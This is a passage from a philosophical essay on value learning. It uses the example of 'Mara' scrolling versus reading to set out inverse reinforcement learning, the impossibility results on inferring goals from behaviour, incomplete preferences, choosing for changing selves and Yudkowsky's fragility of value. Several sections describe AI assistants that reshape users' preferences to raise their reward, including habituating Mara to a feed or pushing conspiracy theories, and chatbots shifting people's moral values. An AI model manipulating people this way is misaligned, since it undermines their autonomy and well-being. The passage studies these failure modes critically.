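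Both fields usually assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Mara scrolls on three evenings out of four and reads on the other, the formula implies that the value of scrolling to her exceeds that of reading by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. But this value includes everything that follows, such as how well she sleeps, so it doesn't show how much reward she gets from the scrolling itself. The scale is also uncertain, because a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same behaviour as a weak preference with little noise. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point.

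Even if people plan perfectly, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose Mara carries her novel upstairs and reads it in bed. One explanation is that she values reading in bed. Another adds a bonus for setting off up the stairs with the book and an equal deduction once she is upstairs. These cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. But if something blocks the stairs, Mara gives up under the first explanation, while under the second she may keep setting off, because she collects the bonus each time and never reaches the place where she would lose it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on behaviour in a single environment can rule out adjustments of this kind.

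This ambiguity is manageable. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation and work out the other rewards from there. For example, they might assume that readers who abandon a serial novel get nothing more from it. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may make false predictions about new circumstances. Observing people in more than one setting also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a person's reward function up to a constant. Some predictions are safe even when the reward function remains ambiguous, because every reward function that fits the data implies them. But all these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions.

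### The easy goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed an "easy goal inference problem" that removes every practical obstacle. In it, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Mara's table would cover every evening she could have and how she would answer any question about her evenings. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was wide open.

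The table allows the system to predict Mara perfectly, but this only allows it to imitate her, including her scrolling. To help her do better than she does on her own, it needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. As Christiano puts it, "The error model isn't an afterthought", because it determines what the system should do differently from the person.

Most error models are very simple, such as the assumption that people choose at random but lean towards better options. Christiano accepts that such models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a better understanding of the brain would solve the problem. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants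 an assistant to maximise. Cognitive scientists might also conclude that the question was never well defined.

A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that when a preference is unclear, the system could try to preserve the person's agency instead. This rule seems sensible, but nothing in the table supports it over any other, so somebody would have to choose it.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the problem into a set of theorems. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns the person's goals into behaviour. The result is a policy, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation:

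policy = planner(reward)

The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to work out the other two. This is a little like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Mara's scrolling is therefore compatible with her wanting to scroll, wanting to read, or wanting above all to avoid screens.

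Someone who tries to help Mara without knowing her reward function can do badly. The standard measure of how badly is regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the chosen policy earns. Suppose that on a single evening Mara can scroll or read, and that each action has a reward between -1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the helper chooses an action worth -1 and the other is worth 1. Choosing at random reduces the largest expected regret. If the helper has her scroll with probability q, the expected regret is 2q when reading is worth 1 and scrolling -1, and 2(1 - q) in the opposite case. Both equal 1 when q is 1/2, and any other q makes one of them larger.

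Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Watching Mara doesn't lower this bound, because every reward function is compatible with what she does.

Three of the pairs that fit a policy are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. The first three rows of the table apply these pairs to Mara. The last row gives the kind of explanation a friend might offer.

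| Planner | Reward for scrolling | Reward for reading | What would help Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Scrolling |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 | 0 | Reading |
| Indifferent: scrolls whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Impulsive: takes whichever is closer to hand | 0 | 1 | Reading, perhaps with the phone in another room |

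All four planners produce the same scrolling. The anti-greedy planner happens to match the friend's view about reading, but applied to the rest of Mara's life, it would imply that whatever she does is the worst thing she could do. A helper would then also have to stop her from eating breakfast and from looking both ways before she crosses the road.

### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists commonly deal with this by preferring the simpler ones. It would be natural to do the same here, since a planner that always does the worst possible thing sounds contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a general preference for simplicity doesn't rule it out. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has three steps:

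1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a very short program can do this. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short programs can also turn the policy into each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the largest number.
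3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation could be.

Another result is that reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse it back, leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. So if the friend's explanation of Mara seems reasonable and is fairly simple, an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite is about equally simple.

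They also argue that reasonable explanations are more complex than degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of "reasonable", which would come close to solving the problem. Their main evidence is how much detail a reasonable explanation has to contain. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of their behaviour has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

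The simplicity results depend on the language used, because a program can be short in one language and long in another. Someone could invent a language in which the friend's explanation of Mara is a single symbol and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even so, the freedom to choose a language does little to solve the problem, because anyone designing one to favour the right explanation of Mara would first need to know that explanation.

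### Friends and economists face the same limit

The proof applies to any observer, human or machine. An economist with perfect data on Mara's evenings would have the same problem, and so would her friend. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies anything about what ought to be. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a goal, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

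Friends nonetheless understand each other fairly well, and different people often agree about what a third person wants and where that person has made mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. Some candidates come from psychological research reviewed by Rawat and Rust, in which people interpret someone's behaviour by assuming that the person weighs costs against rewards and acts on beliefs that may be false. Language models may have absorbed many of the same assumptions from human writing.

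The theorem shows that some assumption is necessary, but not that a good one is hard to find. For example, the modest assumption that Mara's calm remarks about her evenings usually reflect her goals would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Her remarks alone can't establish this, because they are also behaviour that an anti-greedy planner could explain. The regret bound is also a worst case over all possible rewards. If the rewards for scrolling and reading differ by at most 0.2, Mara's expected regret from choosing at random is at most 0.1.

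The theorem also covers only behaviour. A scan of Mara's brain might show that she considers the book before picking up the phone, which would count against a planner that ignores rewards. But someone would still have to decide which processes in the scan are goals and which are interference, as Sotala did in giving liking more weight than wanting.

The two problems may well share this need for normative assumptions. A theory of well-being is partly a proposal about which assumptions are right. Hedonism, for example, implies that Mara is making a mistake whenever another way of spending her evening would add more to her balance of pleasure over pain. But the philosopher wants to know whether people's shared assumptions are correct, whereas a developer may be satisfied with a system that applies them as well as a sensible friend would. This aim is less helpful in Christiano's harder cases,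 such as designing a city, because friends don't have reliable shared judgements about them.

A reward function in these models represents what a person is trying to achieve, and achieving it need not be good for that person. Someone who donates to charity, for example, may achieve their aim without benefiting from it. So a philosopher would still have to work out what is good for the person, even if the reward function were known.

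### Making assumptions about mistakes

More recently, researchers have mostly accepted that some assumption is needed and studied how much a particular one lets them infer about goals. Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the goals of people with limited rationality, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 begin to address the problem.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook something when they demonstrate a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may pay attention to spills but not to the laptop on the table. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations leave unclear and asks for new demonstrations focused on those features. It then treats the person as highly rational about those features in the new demonstrations and much less rational about the rest. The designers have built in the assumption that people choose more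 reliably when they are paying attention. This is plausible, and if it holds for Mara, an assistant should give more weight to evenings when she stopped to think before picking up her phone.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering a love of thrillers. The weakest assumption they study is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do well by simply assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. The total loss from this strategy is at most slightly more than the limit on the learner's own regret. But no method can reliably recover the full reward function. If someone settles on thrillers, we learn that thrillers are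 best for them, but not by how much, or whether they would prefer a comedy to a documentary.

An observer can learn more from people who still choose with some noise after they know what they like, because how often they choose each option then shows how much they like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for such learners, counting choices gives increasingly accurate estimates of all the rewards, as long as the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are and what the rewards add up to. Both results depend on people eventually getting it right, and the disagreement about Mara is about whether to assume this. If she is a no-regret learner and has settled into scrolling every night, then scrolling is best by her own reward function.

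Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who misperceive how well their choices turn out. Suppose that 40 per cent of Mara's evenings with the phone and 60 per cent of her evenings with a book are good, but that she remembers half of her bad evenings as good ones. She will think that 70 per cent of the phone evenings and 80 per cent of the book evenings were good, and will behave exactly like an unbiased person for whom these higher figures are true. Biechy and colleagues prove that for a fixed bias of this kind, no method that relies on actions alone can tell whether a person is biased any better than guessing would.

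Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. Someone who is confident that an option is good tends to discount evidence against it, and the paper shows that they may stay with a worse option forever. An observer can detect this bias by intervening. If an app made Mara's feed reliably disappointing for long enough, an unbiased Mara would stop using it, while one with a strong confirmation bias would discount the bad evenings and continue. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many bad evenings the test requires for a given margin of error. The test can fail to detect fixed biases. If Mara's only bias is missing some good evenings, she will recognise the bad ones and stop, as an unbiased person would. It is an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

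The method assumes that everyone agrees on which evenings are good, so it can show that Mara misjudges her evenings, but not whether she judges them by the right standard. Anderson and colleagues, who are economists, used the same approach to study professional tennis. Unlike an evening, a tennis game has rules for what counts as winning, and servers obviously want to win. Knowing this goal, the economists could infer from the players' choices that the players had mistaken beliefs about which serves work best.

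Getting the assumption slightly wrong need not be disastrous. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses demonstrators who are somewhat mistaken about a task's objective. More demonstrations never remove the resulting error, but the inferred reward function leads to decisions about as good as the demonstrator's own. This result is reassuring for tasks people already do well, but less so when the aim is to correct the demonstrator.

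### Inferring values from other values

People have many preferences that they never get a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares this preference, because a scorpion would threaten other things that nearly everyone values, such as their health.

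De Font-Reaulx argues that values in general have this instrumental structure. The value of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference they expect it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccination would reduce her chance of flu from 20 to 5 per cent, and avoiding flu is worth 10 to her. The vaccination is then worth 1.5 to her, even if she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake. An observer can also infer from her getting vaccinated that she wants to avoid flu. A standard utility function can't support either inference, because it records how much Miriam values each outcome but not why.

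This helps value learning because it answers part of Sotala's complaint that preferences don't include reasons, and greatly reduces what a system has to learn from behaviour. It also clearly defines one kind of mistake. If Mara scrolls only because she thinks it helps her sleep, but it keeps her awake, her scrolling is a mistake by the standard of her own more basic values.

De Font-Reaulx's approach is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it assumes that people value things as means to their ends in a broadly rational way, which is a normative assumption, although an attractive one. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of someone who smokes because they think it is harmless. The means-end structure also doesn't help when basic values conflict. If Mara values both being absorbed in her phone and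 being well read, each for its own sake, neither is a failed attempt to achieve the other.

### Options that a person cannot rank

All these methods assume there is a ranking to find, but people sometimes can't rank their options even when they know everything relevant about them. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, defends an argument for this by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier than the other. If they were equally tasty, a small improvement to one should make it tastier than the other. Yet the person may find the pie tastier with whipped cream and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang concludes that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal.

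Decision theorists describe similar cases as incomplete preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) calls two options incommensurable for an agent who prefers neither and is not indifferent between them. Standard theory rules this out with an axiom of completeness, often on the grounds that people do choose in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that theorists have doubted the axiom from the beginning, and that several have denied that rationality requires it. This doubt seems right, because a person who has to pick something will do so whether or not they have a preference.

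Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* how forced choices of this kind can make a rational person look careless. Suppose Mara cares about learning and about company. An evening with a novel scores 8 for learning and 2 for company, and an evening with a friend scores 2 and 8. If she has to choose, she weights the two scores, but the weights vary a little from evening to evening. With a weight of 0.55 on learning, the novel wins by 5.3 to 4.7. With a weight of 0.45, the friend wins by the same margin.

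An observer who assumes that Mara has a single scale of value will see her reverse her choice for no apparent reason. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the weights vary only slightly, her choices closely match those of someone who has one scale and makes random errors. The observer would conclude that the two evenings are about equally good and that Mara is bad at telling which is better, though she has made no error. The observer could tell the difference by noticing that she never chooses an option worse on both counts. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives another reason not to treat all such reversals as noise. People's choices shift systematically with how someone presents the options, and random errors would not produce a regular pattern.

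Mistaking a conflict for an error can have practical consequences. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, an AI system can act on its own recommendation or let the person decide. If the system treats its estimate of the person's preferences as certain and the person as prone to errors, letting them decide is never its best option. Developers often train language models on data from people who have to say which of two answers is better, even if they can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start.

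Their remedy is to let people report that they can't rank two options, and to learn several scales of value instead of one. In a simulation with 100 choices, their method recovered two hidden scales well enough to reproduce the person's choices. A system that uses such scales can recommend an option that is better on every scale and otherwise leave the decision to the person. This weakens Goodman's claim that hard choices limit AI in general, because the limit he identifies applies to systems that reduce everything to a single number.

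Goodman's claim about what such a choice reveals is stronger. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. If Mara decides to become a reader in this way, her decision helps make reading the better choice for her, and a system could not have learned this from her earlier behaviour. A theory of well-being can stop at the claim that neither evening was better for her before she decided, but an assistant that plans her evenings needs a rule for what to do until then, and the obvious one is to ask her.

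## Formal models of preferences that the system can change

Asking Mara what she wants is less helpful if her answer depends on what the assistant has already done. Suppose she valued an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of scrolling at 2 before she got into the habit of scrolling, but values reading at 1 and scrolling at 12 afterward. An assistant that could cause or prevent the habit would have to decide which set of preferences to satisfy.

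Better information doesn't settle this. People's values drift, and people sometimes change them on purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that in those cases the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Both Maras could know everything relevant about books and feeds and still disagree.

### Choosing for a future self

Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for people making decisions about their own lives. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In one of his examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or work in conservation. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their work, and once hers had adapted,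 police work would suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her today.

L. A. Paul argues that some choices of this kind are even harder, because people can't know what they are choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that transformative experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and another, in Paul (2019), is an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, but nobody can say in advance how much they would value being a vampire.

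Critics reply that people often know enough. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. And if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, it seems rational to look, even if nobody can describe what is inside. Paul answers that people who choose this way rely on other people's valuations, whereas an authentic choice has to rest on their own. Paul may be right about authenticity, but an assistant estimating how Mara would feel about the feed can reasonably use other people's reports. Even with a perfect estimate, the assistant would not know whether her later feelings should count.

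Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt that they always should. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), he discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences of this kind adaptive.

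It is hard to say which adaptations are suspect. A Stoic who trains himself to want less also fits his desires to the world, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. Awareness distinguishes him from the fox, whose desires change without his noticing, but it doesn't work as a general test. Most people came to love the food they grew up with without noticing, and few would say they should distrust their taste for it.

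Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her example of two students in a music class. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants to love music for its own sake but doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate for getting through a symphony. Callard thinks Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines what appeals to her now with the outlook of the person she is trying to become. Her account also applies to Paul's main example, becoming a parent. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks people don't become parents all at once, because they imagine parenthood and spend time around children first.

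Katsafanas doubts that special reasons are necessary. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind, so he kept at it until he loved running itself. Ordinary reasons explain each run, and he gained more of them over time. For an assistant, this dispute matters less than the fact that Jane was trying to change and the habituated Mara was not. Still, aspiration can't be the only legitimate way to acquire a value, because people also come to love things they never set out to love.

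Pettigrew proposes a calculation. He compares a person to a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. She should use her present beliefs, but the value she gives each outcome should be a weighted average of the values her selves would give it. If Mara keeps reading, she stays as she is, and all her selves value reading at 10. If she takes up the feed, and her habituated selves together have weight w, the result is

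2(1 - w) + 12w = 2 + 10w

This exceeds 10 only if w is more than 0.8. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share the present self's values and memories, and to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit her. A self who has stopped caring about books would therefore get less weight, which favours reading.

The main difficulty is that rationality doesn't determine the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the proposal on Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity but knows he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's emphasis on shared values supports making the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to side with her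 more generous future self. Pettigrew can allow for this by giving morally better values more weight, but then the answer comes from the moral judgement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that the proposal treats future selves too much like other people and that it assumes the values of different selves are comparable. The second assumption matters a great deal in Mara's case. If we halve the habituated Mara's numbers, to 0.5 for reading and 6 for scrolling, she still prefers scrolling by the same ratio. But the feed now scores at most 6, so no weighting favours it. Pettigrew has proposed a way to put the selves on a common scale, but it is an open question whether any such method succeeds.

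### A model in which the assistant can change Mara

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically for AI systems. It replaces a single fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things. An action can change θ as well as the world. The same person can then score the same evening differently as θ changes, so someone has to decide which scores count.

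Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about. In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he were to stop believing. Most people would trust the current Bob, but they note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The correct answer therefore can't depend on the numbers alone, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

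In a formal version of Mara's case, an assistant plans 30 evenings and gives her either a book or the feed on each one. Five evenings of the feed permanently habituate her. Without the assistant, she would read every evening and stay as she is. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose values score each evening | What Mara gets | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
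| Real-time reward | Mara's on that evening | The feed, 310 to 300 | Rewards changing her if the change pays off later |
| Final reward | Mara's after the last evening | The feed, 360 to 300 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Mara's at the start | Books, 300 to 60 | Holds her to her starting values |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Books | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
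| Constrained real-time | Mara's on that evening, but the assistant may not alter how her values develop | Books | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic | Mara's tonight, ignoring all later evenings | Books | Can change her by accident, and can't plan |
| Privileged | Those of one version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version's, none of which may do worse than without the assistant | Books | Often allows only inaction |

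Real-time reward scores each evening by the preferences Mara has that evening, which seems fair. The feed earns 2 on each of the first five evenings and 12 on each of the other 25, for a total of 310. Thirty evenings of reading earn 300. The two plans tie over 25 evenings, and the feed earns more over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than any they could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

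Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It can make slow forms of influence impossible or not worthwhile, but it also leaves later harms out of the system's calculations. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but gradually makes people trust a site less, so a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will choose it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. A myopic assistant wouldn't set out to habituate Mara, but it would still do so if the feed's novelty made the first five evenings worth 11 each.

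Final reward favours influence even more. People often judge things better in retrospect, which is a reason to use their later views. But an assistant that can shape those views gets the maximum score for habituating Mara, because final reward also uses her new values to rescore the evenings she disliked at the time. The assistant would prefer the feed with a horizon as short as five evenings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to final reward, because people rate each answer after reading it.

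Initial reward protects Mara from the feed only because she starts out as a reader. If the assistant arrived after she was habituated, it would keep her scrolling, and it would try to restore the habit if she later lost it. The objective can also lead the assistant to change people's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him at it, even if he was miserable.

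Suppose the 30 evenings offer a music course instead of the feed, with the same numbers. Mara values an evening of music at 2 at first and at 12 after five evenings, when reading seems dull by comparison. She might be very glad that somebody introduced her to music. But every objective gives the same result as before, except the privileged one, where the designer can choose a different version of Mara for each case. Initial reward and the rule that no version of Mara may do worse both forbid the course, because her first self would lose 8 points an evening. Real-time and final reward favor the course for the same reason they favored the feed.

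The obvious difference is that Mara might want to become someone who loves music, as Jane does, without wanting to become someone who loves scrolling. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent this wish directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. Adding such scores would help in Jane's case, but it wouldn't settle what to do when people have no view about a change, or when their views about it change too.

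The two remaining attempts to avoid bad influence depend on what would have happened without the assistant. If Mara would have picked up the habit from her friends, the natural-shifts objective judges her later evenings by her habituated values, and the constrained one doesn't allow the assistant to prevent the habit. Once someone has used an assistant for years, it is often unclear what "without the assistant" means. The privileged objective avoids this problem, and Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition under it. But it requires choosing which version of Mara has the values that count, and idealisation was supposed to solve that problem.

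The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change Mara, so these failures don't come from the designer's ignorance. The examples are very simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

### Replies and extensions

Most methods for training and evaluating language models still assume that people's preferences are fixed, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026). But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

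*Constructive Alignment* is the most direct reply to Carroll and colleagues. It objects that their strictest test would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes. Since influence is unavoidable, the paper proposes to limit it. A system should improve people's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within constraints on how it changes them. One constraint limits how much a person's passing wants can conflict with their deeper commitments. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, not reject the overall course of events.

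Neither constraint clearly protects Mara. Once habituated, she wouldn't reject what happened, since it went very well by her standards. Habituation might also reduce her inner conflict, because someone who no longer cares about reading wouldn't feel torn about it. The paper also calls for limits on manipulation, and Mara's protection would depend mostly on these. Its target is the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, so a designer would still need an account of how the two combine.

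*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to their past values. In its model, experience pulls a person's values towards those that suit their circumstances, while the assistant pulls them back towards its slightly outdated picture of the person. Suppose that at each step the assistant closes 30 per cent of the gap between Mara's values and its picture of her, and updates that picture by 10 per cent of the gap. If her circumstances change at a steady rate, and we leave out the influence of friends and random variation, the equations imply that her values end up 1 + 0.3/0.1 = 4 times as far behind her circumstances as they would be without the assistant. If the assistant updated its picture fully at each step, they would be only 1.3 times as far behind.

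This is a good argument against freezing Mara's values, but updating them quickly is also a problem because people in the model keep using an assistant that agrees with them, even if both have lost touch with their circumstances. The model also measures success by how well people's values fit their social environment. By that standard, the fox may be better off for giving up on the grapes. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

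A system that tries to follow real changes in a person's preferences also has to distinguish them from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, in the same session or a later one, participants changed their answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants also considered fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered or they may have been tired, and their choices alone don't show which.

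People's own accounts can help separate distorted values from genuine development, but only partly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, had to write its own test for this. The test is whether the AI led users to adopt moral positions that feel foreign to their authentic selves, and one sign is that they later describe being "talked into" a position. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it can't detect an influence so complete that the person never regrets it, which is the kind that final reward favours most.

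### Parents, teachers and optimisers

People have always shaped each other's preferences. Parents make children practise the piano hoping they will come to enjoy it, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that schools teach tolerance and public health campaigns try to reduce the desire to smoke. Nobody has a general theory of which of these changes are legitimate. Any account that bases a person's good on their preferences needs such a theory, and so does an assistant that aims at their good, so specifying a person's good and value learning seem to share this difficulty.

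Other theories of well-being avoid the question of whose preferences count, but they have their own problems. A hedonist can add up Mara's pleasure on each evening without asking which self has authority. If her numbers measure pleasure, this sum is the real-time objective, which favors the feed. An objective list theory also avoids the question, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

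Unlike a parent, a powerful system could compare every kind of influence it can find and choose the one that scores best. A mother who wants her daughter to love music has only a few methods to choose from and can't work out which of a thousand possible childhoods would produce the most satisfied adult. If some routine would lead Mara to value staring at a blank wall at 50, that routine would score higher under final reward than either music or the feed. Elster worried about planners who take adapted preferences as given, but this system could score higher by producing them. An optimiser with slightly wrong weights will also look for the cases that a philosopher with the same weights would misjudge, and bring them about.

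Developers, unlike theorists of well-being, can restrict what the system does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage to help each other without a theory of changing selves. An assistant could tell Mara about the music course, explain that people who take it often read less afterwards, and let her decide each week whether to continue. This approach works less well for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because people use these in order to change and may not be able to judge the change until it has happened.

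## Arguments about how exact a specification must be

If Mara decides each week whether to continue with the music course, the assistant can work from a rough idea of what is good for her, because she can correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that a powerful enough system leaves no room for such mistakes. If he is right, developers need an account of human values at least as complete as any that philosophers have tried to give. Others think a much less complete account would be enough.

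### The complexity and fragility of value

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and avoids futures in which anybody presses it. A falling beam kills the user before they can press it.

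Forbidding explosions doesn't solve the problem, because the mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. Asking that she survive isn't enough either, because the user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and whether she ends up on a desert island far from everyone she knows. A human rescuer would take all this into account without being told. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepts that a finite description could cover every judgement a person would make, but thinks it would be very long, which is what he means by the complexity of value.

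In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misreading the parable as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand human values. He meant it to show how much information has to go into a system's goals, however well the system can predict what people want. The parable is therefore about specifying values and getting a system to adopt them, rather than about whether it can learn what they are.

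In the story, the danger of a badly worded wish also depends on how powerful the device is. Suppose that without the device, the mother has a 20 per cent chance of an ordinary rescue and a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion throwing her clear. If the device multiplies the odds of the explosion relative to the rescue by a thousand, the rescue is still 200 times as likely, and the wish is fairly safe. If it multiplies those odds by ten million, the explosion is 50 times as likely as the rescue, and the wish is probably fatal.

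Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future almost worthless. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. One that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discoveries, would turn itself into Nozick's experience machine. One that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

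Neither complexity nor fragility implies the other. If the value of a life were the sum of a thousand separate goods, it would take a long time to write down, but leaving out one good might make little difference. If it were the product of three goods, the formula would be short, but a life that completely lacked any one of them would be worth nothing. So a long list of things people care about does not show that an incomplete list would be disastrous.

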